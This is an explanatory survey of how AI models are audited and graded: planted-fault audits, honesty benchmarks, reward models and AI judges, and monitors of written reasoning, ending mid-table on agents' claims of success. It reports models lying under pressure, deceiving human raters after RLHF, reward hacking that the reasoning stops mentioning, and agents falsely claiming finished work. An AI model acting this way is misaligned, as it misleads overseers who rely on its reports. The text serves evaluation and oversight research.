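Nobody has a list of an ordinary model's faults, so an audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret. To avoid this problem, researchers can train a fault into a model and ask an auditor who doesn't know about it to find it.

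Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 faults. The faults included favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations on AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. Half the models learned their fault from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then gave every model either weaker or stronger training not to admit the fault when asked.

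The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the fault. Another language model decided whether any guess matched the fault. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the fault |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts and their summaries | 30.9% |
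| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A second model that writes text for the target to continue (the best tool) | 58.0% |

Under the honesty tool, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following up these false confessions. Planting the fault made it possible to tell that the confessions were false. In an ordinary audit, with no known answer to check against, they could easily pass for discoveries.

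The study also gives some idea of what transcript audits miss. The agent investigated four models with each fault, for a total of 64 runs per fault. Given the 50 most worrying Petri transcripts for each model, it detected excessive deference to users in 41 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it detected withholding information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without the transcripts. With Petri, the agent tended to rely on the summaries instead of exploring for itself. The study used the first version of Petri with its default scenarios, many of them about sabotage, so the result is weak evidence about the larger audits that Anthropic runs.

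Readers can use a detection rate to calculate how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a fault. Suppose one model in ten has a fault like these, and the auditor never reports a fault that isn't there. If the auditor finds 58 per cent of the faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10 to 4.5 per cent. The agent succeeded in only 22.2 per cent of runs, averaged across the tools, on the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. At that rate, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8 per cent.

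Several features of the design make these rates uncertain. With ten guesses, an agent could match the planted fault by luck. If a guess made without looking had a 2 per cent chance of matching, ten different ones would have about an 18 per cent chance. On the other hand, Llama already showed some bad behaviours before anyone planted a fault. An agent that reported one of those would be right about the model but score nothing, because the reference lists only the planted fault. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also find more.

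The harder problem is whether planted faults resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make a planted fault easier to find than one that emerged gradually. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that narrow training can also damage the model in ways that make the fault harder to find. They examined 80 published "model organisms" (models with a planted fault), each with a hidden rule for deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. In ordinary conversation, the models' quality score was about 86 per cent of the original model's. Training had taught them to reply with a single "yes" or "no", so an auditor who asked for an explanation could get none.

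In a second collection of 19 models, Wang, Bau and Wallace tested the logit lens, a tool that shows which words score highest partway through a model's calculations. It revealed the planted habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). So a tool might fail in a planted-fault audit because the model is damaged, and work better on an intact one. It isn't clear whether AuditBench's rates are too high or too low for natural faults.

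### Honesty tests that elicit the belief separately

Many tests of "honesty" ask factual questions and compare the answers with the truth. This is a valid check of accuracy, but a model that gives a wrong answer may have learned something false. Showing that it lied requires knowing what it would have said if it were answering honestly.

In each of the 1,500 examples in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), one prompt pressures the model to assert something false, for instance in a press statement. In separate prompts, the model answers neutral questions about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, it also answers two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, MASK treats them as the model's belief. A language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims.

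One example concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. It was 11.4 per cent, so the possible verdicts include these:

| Answer under pressure | Neutral answer | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest | Accurate |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie | Accurate |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Avoids the question | Above 5% | Not a lie | Accurate |

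In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test of accuracy labelled as a test of honesty would have ranked many of these models in the wrong order. Among the 30 models in the main test, Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent.

The headline score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so it favours evasive models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4 per cent, but no model shown was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples, so Claude avoided the question or had no consistent belief in at least 27 per cent. These models are now old. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 88.3 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and about 45 per cent for Code World Model.

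Whether MASK is a correctness check depends on how belief is defined. Ren and colleagues define it as the model's consistent answer when nothing pushes it to lie. By that definition MASK is a correctness check, because the program compares the model's statement with its belief. But both answers come from the same model, as did the net amount and the total on the misread invoice. A model that had learned to give the same false answer in both settings would be in the third row of the table, alongside models that had merely learned something false.

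In one of MASK's six categories, the prompt states the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that this category needs no neutral questions, because the grader can compare the model's statement with the facts in the prompt.

The extraction step also makes mistakes. On 150 hand-labelled examples, the automatic verdict matched the human label 86.4 per cent of the time. Some disputed cases depend on the specification instead. In one category, the user supplies a draft containing a falsehood and asks the model to continue it. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector that flagged a model for continuing a draft that credited George Washington Carver with inventing peanut butter. MASK's judge had decided that the model hadn't committed itself to the claim. Cases like this made up 11 of the detector's 13 apparent false alarms in the category. Either verdict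 could be right, depending on whether continuing someone's draft counts as asserting what it says.

Even a perfect grader would show only whether the model lied in these examples. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception, and found no statistically significant relationship. With only 12 models, the study could easily have missed a real one, and playing a deceptive role well depends partly on skill. Models may also recognise the examples as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses MASK prompts as typical test-like inputs, in contrast to conversations with real users.

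### Questions about values

The simplest way to test a model's values is to ask it to choose. Ren and colleagues used a method close to a multiple-choice test to investigate why some models lied more than others. They asked the models about their preferences among 530 outcomes and calculated from the replies how much each model valued each outcome. Ten outcomes described honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet with all the cash, and ten described dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. The researchers measured how much a model valued honesty by the difference between the average values it gave the two groups.

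A program can easily grade multiple-choice answers by checking which option the model picked. But a model can pick the honest option without behaving honestly, so the score has to be compared with evidence from outside the test before it can be used to judge how the model behaves.

In MASK, models that valued honesty more in their answers to the questions lied less under pressure. The correlation was −0.52 across all the examples, and stronger when Ren and colleagues left out those on which a model had no consistent belief. The answers therefore gave some information about how the models behaved. But if both measures followed a bell curve with a correlation of −0.52, using the answers to predict which of two models lies less would give the wrong order for about one pair in three.

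## What do reward models and AI judges reward?

If a grader accepts wrong answers in an evaluation, the score is misleading, but if a reward model accepts them during training, the language model learns to give more of them. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

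### How a reward model learns from raters

Suppose raters who can't see an invoice compare two replies to a question about its total. One reply gives only the correct total, 1,656.25 euros. The other gives the wrong total, 1,665.25 euros, with a neat explanation. Three in four raters prefer the second reply.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method, called the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

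P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r<sub>B</sub> − r<sub>A</sub>))

Developers train the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. To predict that three in four raters prefer the reply with the wrong total, the model has to score it about 1.1 points (the natural logarithm of 3) above the reply with the right total. The raters could judge only plausibility, so the reward model learns to score plausibility.

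The raters' choices determine only the differences between scores, as a statistical account also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Adding 100 to every score would not change the model's predictions of those choices, so a score is not the probability that an answer is right. When Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, treated one reward model's scores as probabilities, they got about 0.90 for a set of answers of which 47 per cent were right.

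Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the raters can't see what matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and a rater who sees no errors thinks there is an 80 per cent chance the installation worked. The rater values a clean log at 0.8 and a log with an error at 0, so when an installation fails, the assistant can raise its reward from 0 to 0.8 by hiding the message. Even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model would learn the rater's estimates instead of the true values.

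Lang and colleagues prove that if a model does best by the values raters assign but not by the true values, then compared with the truly best model, it leads raters to overestimate its results more, sacrifices some performance to keep them from underestimating it, or both. It might do the second by filling the log with needless detail, for example. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. If developers know what raters believe when they see each log, they can sometimes infer the true values from the raters' comparisons, but sometimes the comparisons don't contain enough information.

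Reward models also acquire preferences that their raters don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges on features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. They preferred the more structured answer 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer one 60.1 per cent of the time. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

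Correcting one such preference can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) finds that correcting for length is most likely to strengthen the preferences for expressed confidence and sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever the user believes. It also cites a method of balancing length that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore aims only to stop reward models from preferring a wrong answer to a right one just because of its length. On grade-school maths, removing the reward model's internal signal for length achieved this without lowering its accuracy. But testing whether length has this effect requires questions with known answers.

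### When people are the judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how such training affects people's judgement. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model fitted to judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. In the other task, they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Evaluators then had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program.

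| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training but made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy rose and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

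Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs had made the reading task nearly impossible. The software cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer, and the reward model never received the passage. They reran the version with the general reward model, gave both models the full text, and used a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had ended at about 50 per cent.

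Another run kept the newer model but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original set-up, didn't fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to be right, but something else in the original set-up contributed to the drop in accuracy.

A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that many developers shorten texts this way, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. That may describe some raters well, but it means the reading experiment shows what happens when the reward can depend only on plausibility. It provides little evidence about RLHF in which the reward model has the source. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where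 about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions had been cut short. They also accept that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead.

### Training against an AI judge

In the experiment described earlier, Qwen3-4B answered maths questions with its reasoning suppressed and then judged its own answers. Zhou then trained the model on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, the model wrote and judged four answers to each of 128 training questions. The training paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and made the model more likely to write the accepted one.

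Meanwhile, a program compared the final answers with an answer key. The key was not given to the judge or used in the training, so the comparison could show whether a rise in acceptance reflected better answers. On the full test set, acceptance rose from 72 to 94 per cent while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. After the training, the judge accepted 91 per cent of the wrong answers. The evidence a pass gave that an answer was correct fell from 0.6 bits to about 0.1 bits.

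The model was judging itself, so it might have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the new answers. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 89 per cent of the wrong ones, up from 65 per cent, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and well laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes. Zhou also repeated the training, this time rewarding answers that matched the answer key. The gap between acceptance and accuracy then stayed the same, and accuracy rose by 3 points.

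Judges that had played no part in the training accepted more of the wrong answers too.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, which gave the reward | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run in which the panel did best. Over three runs, the panel accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers on average after training. In 117 of the 255 cases where all three judges newly accepted an answer, none had accepted the model's answer before training. Using the whole panel as the reward gave worse results, with the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rising from 41 to 73 per cent and that of a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rising from 56 to 85 per cent.

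### Why panels share their mistakes

When one AI judge rates a wrong answer highly, others tend to do so too, even if they come from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent judgement a panel contains. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the reference. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes for k judges:

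k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8. On two similar data sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

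Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that the majority rejected. This objection applies less to exam questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

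As AI judges become more accurate, their remaining mistakes may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the one it is grading. This needs no reference answer or second model.

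| What Qwen3-4B does as a judge | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|
| Grades the answer it sees | 90.6% |
| Has an instruction to solve the problem itself and reject if unsure | 71.9% |
| Writes its own answer first, with the other answer in view | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the other answer | 1.0% |

The two middle rows come from the sample of 128 questions, so 1.2 per cent is about one wrong answer in 90, but the difference from 71.9 per cent is far too large to be chance. A Llama judge improved in the same way, to 3.5 per cent.

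Working alone, the judge solved 93 per cent of the problems, but when it was shown an answer it usually accepted it, even when told to recompute. Zhou calls this anchoring. If the judge writes its own answer first, its verdict is based on an independent recomputation. This is a correctness check, although the judge can still solve the problem incorrectly.

The experiment's setup favoured this remedy because the required format lowered the answering model's accuracy but not the judge's. A developer who had such a judge could use its answers as a fairly accurate answer key. In practice, the model in training would normally be allowed to reason too, so the judge's advantage would be smaller. In at least one of Zhou's experiments, the judge was also allowed up to 2,048 tokens when it solved the problem itself, compared with 256 for ordinary grading.

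Zhou then based the training reward on the version in which the judge doesn't see the answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The new reward prevented the inflation, but accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

### A limit on false acceptance, and where it breaks down

Suppose the judge reaches its own answer without being influenced by the one it is grading, and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false acceptance rate therefore satisfies

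f ≤ 1 − s

where s is the share of problems that the judge solves, counting only those that the model got wrong. Zhou puts this limit at about 7 per cent for the maths questions. The measured rate was lower because the judge and the model seldom made the same mistake. The 71.9 per cent in the table is ten times the limit, which indicates that the judge's verdict depended on the answer it saw.

The limit in this formula depends on how often the judge fails on the problems the model gets wrong, not on how often it fails overall. Those problems tend to be hard, so the judge may fail on them as well. Suppose it solves 93 per cent of all problems but only 60 per cent of those the model gets wrong. The limit is then 40 per cent, rather than the 7 per cent implied by its overall accuracy. If the judge and the model also shared their wrong answers as often as the models in the Colombian law test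 did, the judge would accept about 35 per cent of the model's wrong answers.

Solving the problem before judging doesn't help a weak judge. Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and compared their verdicts with the results of hidden tests. Writing a solution first reduced the gap between acceptance and true success from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

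The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly. Two correct proofs or two good essays won't match word for word, so a judge that has written its own must still decide whether the other one is as good, and appearance can again mislead it. In longer training, the model could also learn the judge's mistakes, because it earns a reward for repeating them, and f would then rise towards the limit. Zhou's training lasted only two rounds, which is probably too short to show this.

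### When the gap is small

The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot be as large when a model is more accurate, as the formula given earlier implies. When Zhou let the Qwen models reason normally on grade-school maths, 76 to 88 per cent of their answers were right before training, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. Qwen3-4B answered 64 per cent of harder competition problems correctly, with a gap of 9 points before any training.

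A small gap doesn't mean the judge is reliable. By the end of one run with normal reasoning, the judge was accepting 54 per cent of the wrong answers. The gap was small because only about 16 per cent of the model's answers were wrong at the start. If the developers moved on to problems the model usually fails, the gap could become large again.

The effect also depends on the choice of judge and on chance. Llama-3.1-8B initially accepted only 13 per cent of its own wrong answers, and training on its own verdicts inflated acceptance less than it did for Qwen. With Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs while accuracy stayed flat, and acceptance didn't rise in the other two.

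The wording of the instruction can change whether an AI judge accepts too few programs or too many. When Zhou gave Llama a strict instruction for judging the programs, its acceptance rate was 11 points below the true success rate. With a lenient instruction for the same programs, it was 72 points above.

### Which flaw does training find first?

A judge may have many flaws that a model never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that are given the correct answer but still accept some responses that contain no solution. They found that a flaw's "exposure" predicts which flaw a model will exploit first. Exposure is how often the model already produces the kind of response that triggers the flaw, multiplied by how often the judge accepts that kind of response.

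Training can reinforce a response only if the model produces it and the judge then rewards it. Suppose the model produces one kind of bad response once in 10,000 attempts, and the judge accepts it 90 per cent of the time. The model produces another kind twice in 100 attempts, and the judge accepts it 30 per cent of the time. With 256 responses per training step, the judge rewards the first kind about 0.02 times per step and the second about 1.5 times, so at first, training reinforces the second kind far more often.

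Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against seven judges in 36 runs. In 12 runs, the model learned to exploit a flaw in the judge, and the flaw it exploited first was always the one with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12 runs. The researchers recorded their predictions before training in six further runs and were right every time. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. The model exploited a judge with 97.9 per cent accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3 per cent accuracy in only one.

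The model exploited flaws only on hard problems. The training method compares eight responses to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Most responses to an easy problem earn a reward, so one more accepted response scores only slightly above the average. But an empty response that the judge accepts may be the only one rewarded on a hard problem. Such a response had about 2.6 times as much influence on the model as it would have had on an easy problem.

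This method could help developers decide which flaws to fix before training, but the evidence so far is narrow. The small model originally produced the bad responses only 19 times in 174,760, so Lyu and colleagues first had to teach it to produce them. Exposure also predicts only which flaw appears first, and in several runs that flaw was later replaced by one that the judge accepted more often. Developers can't calculate exposure for a flaw they haven't thought of.

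### Learned rewards and checkable ones

Developers can avoid many of these problems by rewarding something that a program can check.

| Source of the reward | What it consults | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that matches the final answer | A stored answer | It rejects a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Tests of a program | Runs on chosen inputs | It accepts a program that fails on other inputs |
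| An AI judge with a reference | The response and a stored answer | It accepts a response with no solution, or follows a wrong reference |
| A reward model or reference-free judge | The response and what it learned in training | It accepts a plausible mistake |

Lyu and colleagues audited their judges with a matching rule, which agreed with a manual check on 195 of 200 responses. The five disagreements were all correct answers that the rule missed because the model had not put them in the expected box. Such errors withhold reward from correct answers but don't reward wrong ones.

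An AI judge that grades against a reference solution is less reliable when that solution is wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave five models false solutions to grade against. All five became less accurate on the structured questions, and in the most extreme cases all five gave a fully correct answer zero marks because it differed from the false solution.

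Rules and reference answers can't replace learned rewards, because most chatbot requests have no stored answer. Even in maths, a model learns nothing from a matching rule when all its attempts at a problem fail, because they all get the same reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that their small model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 training problems.

Their survey of current practice suggests that developers use both. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when it trained R1 to reason, because of the resources they required and because models learned to exploit them. DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own reward model during training, writing out its assessments according to a rubric, or list of criteria. For Kimi K3, a judge writes a rubric and ranks the answers in a tournament of pairs. A rubric can still reward appearance. In one study that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, 90.2 per cent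 of the rubric weight was for things an answer should contain, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of those criteria.

### Judges that report how sure they are

None of the developers in that survey reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated. A judge is calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers it rates as 80 per cent likely to be right are in fact right. A calibrated judge can give a doubtful answer a middling reward instead of a full one.

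Agnihotri and Kapoor built such a judge from a model with about 27 billion parameters. Given a solution, it outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then used the judge to train Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths. They changed only the reward between runs.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
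|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| The same base model as an ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| The calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| The answer key | 76.9% |

Training with the judge worked as well as training with the answer key, even though the judge had no access to the key. The judge's average reward stayed slightly below the model's true accuracy throughout training, the opposite of what happened in Zhou's experiment.

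The task was easier than Zhou's because the judge was about 16 times the size of the model in training, that model was already right most of the time, and the training lasted only 100 steps. It isn't clear how much calibration contributed. The ordinary judge had received the same adjustment and was less well calibrated, but the 1.3-point difference between the two could be chance. The judge comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor's own company, FuturixAI.

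The judge did worse on the problems that the model mostly failed. It gave those answers an average probability of 28 per cent of being right, but only 17 per cent were. The adjustment had come from a mixture of easy and hard problems, so it didn't suit a set this hard. Labelling about a hundred hard answers and adjusting again might fix this. The model that resulted from using the judge scored 74.1 per cent on the test, compared with 75.3 per cent using the answer key, a difference that could also be chance.

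Such an adjustment changes the probabilities but not their order. If the judge rates a convincing wrong answer above a clumsy right one, it will still do so afterwards, and training will still favour the wrong answer.

Finer scores can help a judge rank attempts somewhat better. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a judge asked for a whole-number score often gives two attempts the same score, as it did in 27 per cent of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. Averaging all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher from 73.1 to 77.5 per cent. When the finer scores were used as a training reward in maths, a model learned about 1.1 times as efficiently as with a right-or-wrong reward. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives the judge no new information about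 the attempt.

Agnihotri and Kapoor found the same problem with code. Of the programs that their judge's unadjusted estimates put at more than 90 per cent likely to be correct, only 74 per cent were. They attribute this to the judge's limited information, since a model that reads a program without running it may miss the unusual input that makes it fail.

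## Can a monitor tell a true account from a plausible one?

An agent that has entered an invoice might report, "I read the total off the invoice and checked that net plus VAT gives the same figure." This report would be just as plausible if the agent had never opened the invoice. A monitor that sees only the report is like an AI judge that grades a program without running it, but monitors can often consult other evidence.

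The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. For the invoice, a monitor might have four kinds of evidence.

| What the monitor reads | What it could establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The final output | The total, and what the agent says it did | Whether either is true |
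| The written reasoning | The steps the agent wrote down before answering | Whether those steps produced the answer |
| The log of actions | Whether the agent opened the invoice and ran the addition | Whether it used what it found |
| The model's internal activity | Whether the model had, say, last month's bill "in mind" as it answered | Whether the tool that reads the activity reads it correctly |

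The log is the best evidence of an agent's actions, as long as the agent can't edit it. Suppose an agent reports that it took a total from an invoice. If the log contains no command that opened the invoice, the report is false, however reasonable it sounds. But the agent could open the invoice and then repeat the total of last month's bill, which was also in its files. The log would look the same as if the agent had used the invoice, so a monitor can't tell from the log where the total came from.

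### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. If last month's bill happened to be for the same amount, the agent's total is right and its explanation is plausible but not faithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. "I picked the largest number on the page" is a poor reason for a total, but it may be what the model did, and the company would want to know.

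Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on a reason that played no part in the prediction. They think this may be the worst case, since an explanation that looked wrong would at least make the judge suspicious.

They also argue that people can't test faithfulness by reading explanations. Readers don't know how the model reached its answer, or they wouldn't need the explanation, so they can only rate how convincing it is. Comparing the model's explanations with ones that people wrote has the same problem, because it rewards the model for giving the reasons a person would have given, even when the model got the answer wrong for some other reason.

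An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its answer. It actually highlights random nouns and verbs when the answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would be false every time.

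Researchers test faithfulness by changing something and observing how this affects the answer and the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg sort these tests by the assumptions each one relies on.

| Test | A faithful explanation should | Assumption | How the assumption can fail on invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the words that the explanation marks as important | Mark words whose deletion changes the answer | Each part of the input contributes separately | The total appears twice, so deleting one copy changes nothing |
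| Change the input slightly | Stay much the same if the answer does | Similar answers to similar inputs come from similar reasoning | A smudge over the total makes the model add up the lines instead |
| Explain two models that give the same answers | Be the same for both | Same answers mean same reasoning | One model reads the total and the other adds net and VAT |

The tests are better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones, because one counterexample shows a mismatch, while no practical number of examples can rule out a mismatch. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, since an explanation simplifies what the model did. They would rather measure how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs, than keep proving that no method is perfect.

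The same idea applies to written reasoning. Suppose the agent gives the right total, and then someone adds a line to the supplier's email saying that the total is probably 1,665.25 euros. If the agent now answers 1,665.25 instead, the added line changed its answer, and reasoning that mentions only the invoice leaves out the cause. Reasoning that mentions the email passes this test, but it may still leave out other things that influenced the answer.

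### When training changes the wording

Training can accidentally make written reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as its designers meant) unintentionally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

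| Measure | Change over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that go with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored the run by counting those terms would have concluded that the penalty was working and that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. But based on the solutions, the model appears to have taken about a quarter more shortcuts.

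A more careful monitor would flag any solution whose reasoning mentioned a hack. Its false acceptance rate, the share of hacks it missed, would have risen from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. If it never flagged an honest solution, reasoning with no mention of a hack would have provided 3.2 bits of evidence of honesty at the start and 1.5 bits at the end. Suppose one solution in five was a hack at first, and the number of hacks then rose by 26 per cent. Hacks would have gone from about 3 to about 11 per cent of the solutions the monitor passed.

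The frequency of the terms fell much faster than the number of hacks mentioned in the reasoning. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Of these, 89 were mentioned in the reasoning at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of only 10 per cent. Most hacks may still have been mentioned, but in fewer or milder words, so a monitor that searched for particular words would have done especially badly.

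In a comparable run without visibility of the reasoning, mentions of hacks stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the effect sizes may not carry over. Google also had to identify hacks by solution features that tend to accompany them, so it may have missed hacks without those features. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

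A model's written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody punishes the model for writing down its thinking, because a model that can do more of its thinking internally has less need to write it down. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

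### Agents that claim success

An agent usually states in its last message whether it finished the task. Unlike an account of its reasoning, this is a claim about the world, so someone can check it by looking at what the agent produced.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) checked five agents' claims of success on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks that scripts grade against experts' answers. A program first searched each agent's last message for a claim of success. The researchers then reran the task's grading script on the files the agent had left. If the script confirmed that the work had failed, they counted the claim as false. They could make this check for 97 of the 108 tasks.

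The claims were tested against the new grade because the recorded score can be wrong. When an agent claims success on a run that scored zero, the agent may have misreported its work, or the benchmark may have misgraded the run.

For the same 97 tasks, they also traced where the answers came from. They used the expert's answer, which the agent never saw, to choose which values in the output to trace. They looked for each value in the results of the commands the agent had run and in the files and instructions it had read. If a value appeared in none of these, an AI judge decided by majority of three votes whether the task had required the agent to calculate it. The last column of the table counts runs in which the agent gave answers without doing the work, mostly by writing values that nothing in the log accounted for and sometimes by copying values it had been given.

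| Agent | False claims of success, out of 97 tasks | Of these, with a concrete defect in the work | Answers without the work, out of 97 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
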